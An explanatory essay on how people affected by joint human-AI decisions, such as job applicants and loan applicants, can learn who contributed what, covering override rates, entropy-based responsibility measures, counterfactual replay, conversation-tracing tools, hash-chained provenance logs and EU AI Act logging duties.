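# How people affected by joint human-AI decisions can learn who did what

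## What a person affected by a joint decision needs to know

A joint decision is a decision or act to which both a human and an artificial intelligence (AI) system contribute. Many decisions that one person used to make are now joint. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application and a loan officer signs the refusal. A language model drafts a police report, and the officer who was at the scene edits and files it. A surgeon operates through a robot that performs some of the movements itself.

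An affected person bears the consequences of a decision but did not help make it or use the AI system. Examples are job applicants, patients, defendants and crash victims. *Information That Matters* (2024), an interview study, uses the nearly equivalent term "decision subjects" for people who are affected by an automated decision and might want to contest it, but do not necessarily use the system. An affected person usually sees only the result, whereas a user can also see what the AI produced and compare it with their own view.

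Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. Software ranks them all, and a recruiter looks at the top 50 and invites 5 people to an interview. The software alone rejects the applicant ranked 300th, whose application nobody opens, while the recruiter rejects the applicant ranked 12th after seeing the ranking. All 495 rejected applicants get the same letter, although no human read 450 of their applications.

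### Use, role, effect and responsibility

An applicant who suspects that a computer was involved in an employer's decision may want to know any of four things: whether the employer used AI, what role the AI had, how much it changed the outcome, and who is responsible for that outcome. People, including many who write the rules, tend to treat these as one question. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a short position paper, criticizes institutions for reducing a complicated process to "Did you use AI?", a question that fits easily on a disclosure form but treats very different kinds of help as equivalent.

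Knowing only that the employer used AI helps the two applicants little, because it is true for both. Ye's own example comes from peer review, in which scientists assess each other's papers before publication. One reviewer uses AI to polish the wording of a review they worked out alone. Another submits objections that a model generated and that they could not defend if challenged. Both would give the same answer on a form that records only whether they used AI.

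The role is what the AI did, at which step, and what the humans did with its output. The same software can have very different roles. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was thinking of buying. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. The researchers modelled three ways of fitting it into the municipality's hiring process:

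- The tool takes in applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement. Recruiters and managers assess everyone else themselves.
- The tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give independently. They still meet to choose a shortlist, with the ranking in front of them.
- The meeting disappears. Candidates above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and the rest drop out without any human having seen them.

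The applicant in 300th place is in the third situation. The applicant in 12th place is nearer the second, in which a person really does decide, but on ground the software has prepared. Brännström and colleagues expect that ground to tilt the decision, since accepting a ranking takes no effort and overriding it means reading a candidate's full answers. This is a prediction from the structure of the process. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so nobody had watched recruiters use it there. (One of the three researchers also co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment.)

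Knowing the AI's role does not show how much it changed the outcome, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The ranking alone decided the result for the applicant in 300th place, since no one else judged the application. But 495 of the 500 applicants would have been rejected under any method, and a recruiter who read every file carefully might well have rejected this one too. The AI's effect is even harder to determine for the applicant in 12th place. The recruiter might have said no regardless, or might have given the file only two minutes because eleven others ranked above it. A single case seldom reveals which, and measures such as the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the AI's recommendation, require many decisions.

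Lawmakers who want to attach duties to AI's influence have to decide how much influence counts. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from January 2027, an automated system "materially influences" a decision when its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The employer's software would probably meet this definition for both applicants.

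The question of who answers for the outcome differs from the other three. Contribution is what a human or an AI system did that shaped the outcome, which is a matter of fact, even when it is hard to establish. Responsibility is a matter of law, ethics or institutional rules, and the facts about contribution do not settle it. The software's contribution to the 300th applicant's rejection is close to total, but software cannot pay damages or reopen a vacancy. The employer bought it and decided that the recruiter would read only 50 files, so a court or regulator would presumably start with the employer. Conversely, the recruiter may be formally responsible for rejecting the applicant in 12th place even if the ranking contributed most to that decision. According to Ye, a trace of who contributed what is evidence for decisions about accountability but does not settle them. In the worst case, no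 person or institution is prepared to stand behind the judgment, and Ye calls this an unowned judgment.

### Why the result does not give the answer

Ye explains why an affected person usually cannot work all this out from the finished product. A person may write every sentence of a text whose angle, limits and criteria came from an AI, and readers cannot tell it apart from a text that an AI wrote almost entirely to carry out a plan the person had already formed. The same is true of the rejection letters. A recruiter could write warm individual letters to people whom the software eliminated, or could read every file and then have software generate all the letters.

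Scores show no more than prose does about who produced them. In the tool that Brännström and colleagues examined, software scored most candidates, but the company that developed it sent a minority to outsourced human evaluators. Nothing in the output marked which candidates these were. The evaluators let earlier answers influence how they judged later ones, while the software scored each answer separately. Two candidates could therefore receive identical totals after quite different assessments, and a recruiter would reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed that the software had produced every score. After the assessment, the company had to disclose which candidates the evaluators had scored, and a simple flag could close this gap.

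Asking the employer may not help either, because employers can be mistaken about their own process. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers had believed that their tools merely supported a human decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so we can't use the finding to estimate how common this is among British employers. It does show that an employer's sincere statement that "our recruiters make the decisions" is weak evidence that they do.

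Decisions made only by people were also hard to reconstruct before the software arrived. In the municipality's existing process, recruiters and managers scored candidates on a four-point scale and then chose a shortlist in a meeting, without formally recording their reasons. An unsuccessful candidate would have struggled to learn who decided what. The municipality has since begun to log such decisions. In either kind of process, people can learn who decided what from a provenance record, which is made while the decision is under way and shows which person, system or tool did what, and in what order.

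### What the knowledge is for

How much an affected person needs to know depends on what they want to do with the information. Brännström and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "the substance of other underlying legal rights often determines transparency's substance." Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see the factors that influenced the decision. Four uses come up repeatedly: giving consent, contesting a decision, claiming compensation and getting errors corrected.

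People need to know what role the AI will have before they consent to a joint decision, an issue that arises mostly in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) point out that "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the operation itself or to the processing of health data, or can raise the separate question of whether the AI's role is material to the patient's choice. Materiality is the established legal test. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) explain in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a service. They also note that doctors seldom mention older decision aids, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, although these affect treatment.

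Patients disagree about which uses of AI they need to be told about. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 survey respondents rated it important or very important that their care team tell them about every use of AI. Some focus group participants in the same study wanted to hear about AI in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring but didn't need to be told about its use in appointment scheduling. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another patient in that study wanted to know both that the opinion was the physician's own and that AI had influenced it. Groups this small can show a range of views but give little evidence of how common each one is.

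To contest a decision after it is made, a person needs to know what happened in their own case and at which step they were eliminated, beyond a general description of the process. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for the US government, treats notice as a precondition for contesting a decision. People should learn that an automated process decided their case "in whole or part", in enough detail to see what they must present in reply. Of the two applicants, the one ranked 300th can object that no person looked at their application, while the one ranked 12th can object that the recruiter misread theirs or relied on the ranking.

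The difference can also decide which rules apply. Under the UK test, set out in the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), a decision with significant effects is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The 300th applicant's rejection seems clearly to meet that test, while the 12th applicant's depends on how seriously the recruiter considered the file. The ICO also expects employers that involve humans to do so consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage, and an employer whose recruiter reads 50 files out of 500 may not meet that expectation.

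In a hypothetical from Brännström and colleagues, a candidate gives hostile replies to two interview questions and scores zero on them, then answers sixteen questions very well but scores low on all of them. The person handling the appeal knows that the software scores each answer separately, so the hostile replies should not have affected the later scores. An offended human evaluator would explain the pattern, and so might a fault in the scoring model. Without a record of whether a person or the software did the scoring, the appeal cannot proceed.

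A person seeking compensation needs to know still more. They generally have to show that the conduct they complain of made a difference, which is the question of effect, and identify the right defendant. The Colorado General Assembly has settled part of this for discrimination claims. Courts must divide fault between a system's developer and its deployer, the organisation that uses it, according to how much each is to blame. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended or provided for and the system materially influenced the decision. So it could matter a lot to the 300th applicant whether the cut-off at 50 followed the developer's instructions or was the employer's own idea. They could not learn this from the letter, and the Act gives them no new right to sue over a missing disclosure, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the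 disclosure duties.

How an error can be corrected depends on where it arose. Landau and colleagues list several sources: the data that trained the system, rules in the software that do not match the law, wrong or incomplete data about the individual, a human who misreads an unclear recommendation, and the errors that a probabilistic tool makes even when everyone does their job. If the software read an applicant's twelve years of experience as two, the applicant can ask the employer to fix the record and rerun the ranking, provided the employer has kept the same version of the software. If the ranking itself is at fault, the provider has to fix it. The other 449 people below the cut-off also have an interest in that repair, though none of them could have spotted the problem from their own file. Many people have a simpler need, which is to know whom to contact. A patient in the cardiovascular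 study wanted to know about the AI because "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact".

### Knowing who did what without knowing how the score came about

Much research on AI transparency deals with the inner workings of models, for example by estimating which features of an application pushed a score up or down. An applicant does not need this to learn that software ranked their application 300th, that the recruiter read the top 50, and that nobody read theirs. Even a flawless account of how the score weighed education against experience could leave them with no idea whether a person ever saw the file. In the municipality's case, the researchers could not describe how the software scored free-text answers, and the model may be too opaque for anyone to do so. But somebody only had to write down whether software or a person had scored a given candidate.

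There is some evidence that people want this kind of knowledge. In *Information That Matters*, the researchers gave 24 people half an hour to ask whatever they liked about either an Austrian system for scoring job-seekers' prospects or a wristband that detects falls. Of their 388 questions, 158 were about the system's context and use, such as why anyone wanted it, how it would fit into existing organisations, and what someone could do about a mistake. Another 187 were about its technical specifications, but many of those came only after the researchers handed out a list of technical questions. Only four were about who was responsible for introducing the system. The study is an imperfect guide to the applicants' situation, because participants were voting on whether to adopt a system, not reacting to a decision about themselves, and some were professionals who would have used it.

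Some challenges require examining the model itself. Landau and colleagues accept that advocates will sometimes need the methods, code and data, and experts to interpret them. An applicant who believes that the ranking penalised her age can't prove it with a list of who did what, because her claim is about how the score was produced. But if she was the applicant in 300th place, she could learn from the list that she should challenge the score rather than the recruiter, who never saw her name.

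## How to measure the human and AI shares of a decision

An employer can record whether software or a person scored an applicant, but it is harder to establish how much each of them shaped the outcome. Researchers have proposed several measures. Some require hundreds of past decisions, some require a detailed recording of a single decision, and one requires only a map of the process. They can produce very different results for the same decisions.

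A bank makes a convenient example. Its software recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

### Counting overrides

If the bank's officers override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, the override rate is 10%. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, researchers who study organisations treat this rate and the accuracy of the overrides as core signs of whether people trust a system to the right degree. Overrides can be hard to count because the bank has to match each officer's action to an earlier output of the software, and systems in use often do not record the link.

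A low correction rate is ambiguous because an officer who checks every file and finds the software right has the same rate as one who clicks "accept" without reading. A high rate could come from careful officers, bad software, or officers who distrust good software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading the rate together with the reasons for each correction, the time officers spent reviewing, and reviews of individual cases.

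*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to find out why officers agree with an AI recommendation. The bank can require a written reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing, audit a sample of the agreements, and make officers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation.

Recording the officer's first judgement is the most informative of these, because it shows roughly what the officer would have decided alone. Suppose officers at first disagree with the software in 200 of 1,000 cases, and still disagree in 100 of them after seeing its recommendations. The recommendations changed 100 decisions. If the officers had disagreed in only 100 cases from the start and stuck to their view, the recommendations would have changed none, but the override rate would still be 10%. The drawback is that an officer who has to judge every file unaided saves little time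 by having the software.

### Measuring what the recommendation leaves open

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a measure that uses the whole pattern of agreement and disagreement between the human and the system. It measures how much of the human's choice the system has not already determined. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies targets while a human operator decides whether to engage. They call the result "causal responsibility", though it measures contribution.

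The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. If two outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the outcome is certain, it is 0. In general, entropy H is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. When the human has the final word, the formula is:

**human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)**

Here X is the human's decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows only how often the officer approves loans. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the recommendation. The human's share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of it.

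Suppose the software recommends approval in 500 of 1,000 cases and refusal in the other 500, and the officer overrides 10% of the recommendations in each group. The officer then approves 450 cases from the first group and 50 from the second. That makes 500 approvals and 500 refusals, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision correctly nine times out of ten, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about 0.469 bits. The human share is 0.469 / 1, or about 47%.

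The 10% is the proportion of decisions that went against the software. The 47% is the proportion of the uncertainty about the decisions that remains once the software's recommendations are known. The second figure is much larger because a prediction that is right nine times out of ten removes only slightly more than half of the uncertainty. The 47% does not measure the officer's share of the decisions or the blame. The other 53% can't be attributed wholly to the software either, because the officer might have reached many of the same decisions without it.

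The two measures can diverge in either direction, as the same calculation shows for other patterns:

| Software recommends approval in | Officer overrides | Override rate | Human share by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | none | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of cases | 1% of each kind | 1% | 8% |
| 50% of cases | 10% of each kind | 10% | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 50% of each kind | 50% | 100% |
| 50% of cases | all | 100% | 0% |
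| 10% of cases | 10% of each kind | 10% | 69% |

An officer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends has a share of 0, because the recommendation still determines the decision. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. So the measure detects independence from the software, even when that independence is worthless. In the last row, the software recommends approval for only 100 of 1,000 applicants. The officer approves 90 of them, and also 90 of the 900 whom the software would have refused, so half of all approvals went against the software. The entropy share reflects this, but the override rate is still 10%.

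Like the override rate, the entropy share doesn't count the human's work when the human agrees with the software. An officer who works through every file and reaches the software's conclusion each time scores 0. Douer and Meyer modelled a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the automation is and has some information of their own. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share fell below 20%, although the operator still authorised every strike. They conclude that a rule requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, since it guarantees that a person is present but not that the person has much influence on the decision. The share was higher when the operator and the system's designers weighed mistakes differently. With automation three times as good as the operator, it rose from under 10% to between 40%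 and 50% if their thresholds for engaging were far enough apart. These figures apply to the model, not to real operators, who are not perfectly rational.

The formula also needs reliable probabilities, which means many cases from a process that stays the same, but people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating at intervals to see whether the figure stabilizes.

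Because the result is an average, it doesn't explain why one applicant was refused. Douer and Meyer discuss an older rule, from Chockler and Halpern, that does apply to single cases. It gives each party a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made a difference. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if either the software or the officer rejects it, and both do. The officer's rejection would have made a difference only if the software had approved the loan. That is one change, so the officer scores 1/2, and so does the software. The scores would be the same if the officer had copied the software, which is one reason Douer and Meyer think the rule is unsuitable for people and machines whose work depends on each other.

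### Changing one step and replaying the rest

Another way to find out what a step contributed is to change it, rerun the rest of the process and see whether the outcome differs. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) examined how to do this for AI agents, which reach decisions through a series of model calls, searches and other actions. He tested the method on an artificial four-step chain where he knew the right answer beforehand.

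Each step produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third are coin tosses that affect nothing. The second is also a coin toss, but it stands for a retrieval, such as looking up a decisive fact. The fourth carries out an action, copying the retrieval's value nine times out of ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval's and the action's values. In the run that Mahale analyses, both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

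The obvious way to estimate a step's effect, redrawing it and rerunning every later step with new random draws, can credit the step with a later step's effect. Redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.5, a change of −0.50. Redrawing the useless first step also gives −0.50, because the retrieval runs again too. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more data would not separate them.

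Mahale then tried an estimate in which the later steps reuse the random draws of the original run. Redrawing the first step now changes nothing, so it scores exactly 0, while the retrieval still scores −0.50. The estimate fails in about one run in ten, when the action reverses the retrieval. The two then always take opposite values, so their average is always 0.5. The retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the action, but these effects cancel and it scores exactly 0. They cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, which he chose as the worst case for his own method. He concludes that a step that scores 0 may still have affected the outcome.

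People can also disagree about which step to look for. A rule by Shah (2026) picks the last step that still had a detectable effect. It picked the action in all 60 runs of the chain. A rule that picks the step with the largest effect under the reused random draws chose the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, since the first concerns where the outcome became inevitable and the second concerns whose choice made the difference.

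Mahale's paper is about steps inside an AI system, but the loan example shows what would happen if its method were extended to treat a person's approval as another step. The software recommends approval half the time, and the officer follows its recommendation nine times out of ten. Shah's rule would always pick the officer, who acts last. The largest-effect rule would pick the software whenever the officer followed the recommendation, because drawing a new recommendation would change the decision half the time, while asking the officer again would change it only one time in ten. It would pick the officer in the 10% of cases where the officer overrode the software. A refused applicant could therefore hear that the officer decided or that the software did, depending on the rule, and both rules are reasonable.

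The extension's obvious weakness is that nobody can rerun a person's decision. An officer who sees the same file again will remember it, and giving it to a colleague measures the colleague. Officers who never depart from the software are also hard to measure. Mahale notes that if a step always does the same thing in the same situation, redrawing it changes nothing and its effect comes out as 0, which he calls "the absence of a measurement". An officer who signs everything would score 0, even if no refusal could take effect without the signature.

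Replaying the software is also difficult. Mahale cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the model's random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts. A replay also depends on what the provider recorded during the original run. Changing one step at a time misses effects that arise only from two steps together. Mahale has not tried the method on a working system because he had no access to one.

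### Finding the step that removed each applicant

Some questions about shares can be answered without probabilities or reruns. Brännström and colleagues draw a hiring process as a network of steps and note who or what performs each one. For any group of rejected candidates, they trace the steps that led to the rejection and check whether a person assessed the candidates at any of them. In the municipality's case, they built the map from documents and more than ten hours of interviews.

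An employer could use the same recruitment tool in any of three ways. If the tool only screens for mandatory requirements, or if its ranking goes to a selection meeting, people reject the applicant in 300th place. If a cut-off replaces the meeting, the software rejects the applicant. The software's share of the decision therefore depends on the process around it.

People still indirectly shape the 450 rejections below the cut-off, because the employer and the provider together wrote the interview template, which sets the questions and how the tool weighs the answers.

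An average would hide the difference between the top 50 and everyone else. If the recruiter's choice among the top 50 does not depend on their order, Douer and Meyer's formula gives the recruiter a share of about 58% of the hiring round. The share is high because most of the uncertainty about who gets an invitation is about which 5 of the top 50 the recruiter will choose. That figure would be badly misleading for the applicant in 300th place.

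The map does not weigh contributions, though, so it cannot settle the case of the applicant ranked 12th. It also shows the process as people describe it, which may differ from what happens. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily. The map would show those friends passing the selection meeting, but they actually took a route that is not on the map.

### Tracing ideas through a conversation

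Many joint decisions have no clear recommendation for a person to accept or reject. An officer drafting a police report with a language model may exchange a dozen messages with it, and each side's messages may influence the other's. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for such cases. It uses the full log of a conversation to estimate who shaped the goals of the work, as well as who wrote the words.

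CoTrace breaks each goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check. If the goal is to plan a day in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model reads the log, lists the requirements and finds the message in which each first appeared. It then looks for earlier messages that influenced a requirement indirectly, such as an AI draft that led the user to ask for something new. Finally, the tool adds up the influence scores for the human and the AI. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the tool was right more than 90% of the time.

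In an analysis of 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal-shaping. It contributed much more to the details, introducing 33% of the individual requirements in ordinary chats about academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A person can therefore set the direction of a document and still leave many of the specific choices to the AI.

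The split also depends on how people phrase their requests. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. By the same logic, a police officer who asks for "a report of the incident" would leave more decisions to the software than one who lists what happened, even if the reports looked similar.

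CoTrace works only with a log, so it cannot measure AI's part from a finished text. It would also miss the officer's own contribution if the officer had decided what to write before opening the program, or had discussed it with a colleague. Kim and colleagues describe the scores as estimates and warn against reading them as measures of responsibility.

### Comparing the record with people's own account

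Asking the human who took part may not settle how much each side contributed. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, ten people planned trips with an AI and rated the contributions, then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The second time, they rated their own part in carrying out the task 1.8 points lower on average, on a five-point scale. Nine of the ten said the tool had shown them something they had not noticed. Their first impressions were evidently unstable, but the new ratings may not be more accurate, because seeing the tool's numbers could have influenced them.

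In *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants each edited two images with AI. They decided what to change in one image, and the AI suggested edits for the other. Fourteen rated their own creative contribution lower when the AI made suggestions, four rated it higher and two gave the same rating. The median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The images and the participants' goals also differed between the two tasks, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference.

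The participants then marked which parts of the AI-suggested image were their own work, the AI's or shared, before they saw a heat map of the recorded activity. For each region, the program had added up the user's chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and acceptances, and then ranked the regions. Regions that users had selected with a brush and described in their own words automatically received the highest score.

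Some participants had forgotten what they contributed. One had marked the buildings as mostly the AI's work, but saw from the record that they had given opinions on how the buildings should look, and changed the answer to shared. Another remembered a forgotten request about a road but still called the road the AI's, because they had argued with the program for some time and then given up. A third had asked for zombies without picturing any particular kind, and objected that the map "gave me the credit for zombies".

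The record was useful as a reminder, but it did not settle who contributed what. Participants often credited themselves with the idea and the AI with how it looked, and counting clicks cannot separate the two. Effort was just as hard to interpret, since twenty messages might mean that the user was directing the work or that the AI kept failing to follow instructions. The scoring rule caused some of the disputes, and the researchers' description of the colours as showing human and AI creative effort probably caused some too. But several people accepted that the map correctly showed what they had done and still disagreed with what it implied about their contribution.

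### Why there is no single percentage

If an employer or a bank reported that a decision was, say, 70% human, the figure would be hard to interpret. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in mathematical research, advises authors against publishing such figures. A percentage "lacks a stable interpretation" unless the authors specify what they are measuring, and time spent and amount of text, for example, would give different answers. Contributions can also depend on each other. A person may simplify a problem in a way that lets the AI prove an intermediate result, which then lets the person finish the proof. The proof depends on both of them, so there is no natural way to divide it.

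The calculation can fail to give a sensible share when effects oppose each other. Suppose an AI system retrieves a document that supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a warning. Mahale constructed a case like this and calculated that 133% of the retrieval's effect passed through the later step. The figure exceeded 100% because the direct effect ran in the opposite direction.

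People may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the logs of students who had used AI for an assignment. The two assistants described the use of AI in broadly similar terms, but for one student, one assistant changed the mark to 0 and the other left it at 100.

*From Formulation to Articulation* recommends that authors describe what the humans and the AI each did and identify the substantial parts that the AI helped to develop. The same approach would suit the refused loan applicant. The bank could truthfully report that its officers override 10% of recommendations, or that by the entropy measure their share is 47%, without telling the applicant whether an officer had read the file.

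## Records made while a decision is being taken

A log entry can show that a loan officer opened a file. Without it, the officer may not remember opening the file a year later, and nobody else can check. The usefulness of a provenance record depends on choices made before anyone applies: which events to store, in how much detail, for how long, and who may see them.

### How to build one

A common starting point is PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing in a fixed state, such as an application, a ranking or a letter. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) draws on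 this tradition for a ledger that links residents' contributions to later changes in a city's AI tools. Mushkani points out that a standard model lets separate systems exchange their records.

PROV also names the relations between these elements. If software scored a job application, the scoring activity "used" the application and "generated" a score. The activity "was associated with" the software, which "acted on behalf of" the employer. Agents in PROV are responsible only in a loose sense, so listing the software as an agent does not settle who must answer for a rejection.

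PROV also has a "was derived from" relation between entities, which record-keepers should use sparingly. An employer can observe that the ranking was on the recruiter's screen when the recruiter rejected someone. If the employer also records that the rejection was derived from the ranking, they are claiming that the ranking influenced the decision, which nobody has observed.

Each entry needs a few details beyond who did what:

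- A time stamp, because it matters whether the recruiter saw the rank before or after reading the CV.
- The version and settings of the model, because the provider may update the software before an appeal.
- What the human saw, since a recruiter who saw only a summary judged something different from the full application.
- What the human changed, with the value before and after.

Here is an invented record for the applicant ranked 12th out of 500 in the hiring example, whom the recruiter rejected.

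| No. | Time | Agent | What happened | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 18:20:14 | Applicant 212 | Submitted a CV and written answers | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10 March, 02:10:31 | Ranking software, version 4.2, settings approved by the HR manager | Used the CV and answers. Produced a summary ("management experience: none"), a score of 81 and rank 12 | 20b9 |
| 3 | 10 March, 02:15:00 | Ranking software, applying the HR manager's cut-off | Sent ranks 1 to 50 to the recruiter | e5d4 |
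| 4 | 10 March, 10:32:10 | Recruiter R7 | Opened the file. The screen showed the rank, score and summary | 913a |
| 5 | 10 March, 10:33:05 | Recruiter R7 | Opened the CV | 4f60 |
| 6 | 10 March, 10:34:02 | Recruiter R7 | Changed "management experience: none" to "3 years". The software did not recalculate the rank | b827 |
| 7 | 10 March, 10:34:20 | Recruiter R7 | Chose "do not invite". Reason: "others have more management experience" | 06dd |
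| 8 | 14 March, 16:00:00 | Letter software, template 3 | Sent the rejection, after R7 approved 495 letters together | c39a |

The applicant could learn from this record that a person opened the file for a little over two minutes and had the rank in view for 55 seconds before turning to the CV. The recruiter noticed that the software had missed three years of management experience, but the applicant stayed in 12th place, a rank based on that mistake. The record for the applicant ranked 300th would show nothing between the cut-off and the letter.

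The hashes in the last column make later edits detectable. A hash is a code that a program calculates from data. The same data always produce the same code, and changing a single character produces a very different one. (Real hashes are much longer than the four characters in the table.) In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If the applicant complains and someone at the employer rewrites the reason in entry 7, that entry's hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate it, entry 8's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

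Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes, so the employer has to keep giving the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. It could also print the hash of entry 7 in the rejection letter, which would give the applicant proof of what the log contained that day. A hash chain exposes only changes made after an entry is recorded, so it would not reveal that a recruiter had typed a polite reason in place of the real one.

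### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

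These purposes concern the system as a whole. Mahale examined the provisions behind each of them and found that a provider could satisfy them all and still be unable to tell which step determined a particular disputed decision. The Act's documentation rules require a general description of how the software components fit together, but not a record of how they worked on a given occasion.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not require a hiring tool's log to name the recruiter or show whether one was involved.

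Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the employer sent its rejection on 14 March, it could delete the log in mid-September, but the provider would have to keep the description of how the software works for years. Article 21 gives competent authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but none of these articles gives the affected person that access.

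Article 73 already requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident. It also forbids the provider, before telling the authorities, to alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. Mahale observes that the article does not specify any record for the investigators to use.

The logging duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit tools. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards. It also says that systems lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay on the market without new obligations if their design does not change materially, so the duties may never apply to an older ranking tool. Systems intended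 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives this date. The affected person's right to an explanation, covered in a later section, took effect on the original schedule.

### The draft logging standard

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the EU's *Official Journal* has published the standard's reference. As of September 2026, Mahale had found no such reference under the Act. He also found that the European Commission, in its request for the logging standard, specified no log content of its own and asked the standards bodies to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". The drafters are therefore referred back to the Act for detail that the Act leaves to the standard.

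The draft is *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Its public enquiry, when national bodies and others could comment, ran until 20 August 2026. Anyone can buy the draft from DIN (2026), the German standards institute, at prices starting from €90.50, although Mahale describes drafts at this stage as not public.

According to its table of contents, the draft covers events that help in analysing hazards, that may indicate a substantial modification, or that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring. It also has clauses on storage, protection and privacy. As in Article 12, the people who review results are mentioned only in the part on remote biometric identification, at least judging by the clause titles. The document is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, rather than for an employer that wants to log its recruiters'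 part in a decision. A companion draft on human oversight, open for comment until 7 October 2026 according to DIN (2026), may cover what reviewers do in more detail.

Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the European draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The international standard provides the technical foundation, which CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes as common capabilities and an information model for logging events. The European draft ties that foundation to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage.

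### What a fuller record would contain

Mahale asks what a provider would have to store for someone to work out afterwards which step caused an outcome. His specification groups twelve requirements into levels. At level 0, a provider stores only what the Act requires.

At level 1, an investigator can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order. Every step has an identifier, a type, a pointer to the step whose output it used, and either its contents or a hash of them. A recorded rule produces the final outcome. Mahale thinks most commercial monitoring tools already reach this level, and the invented record above comes close.

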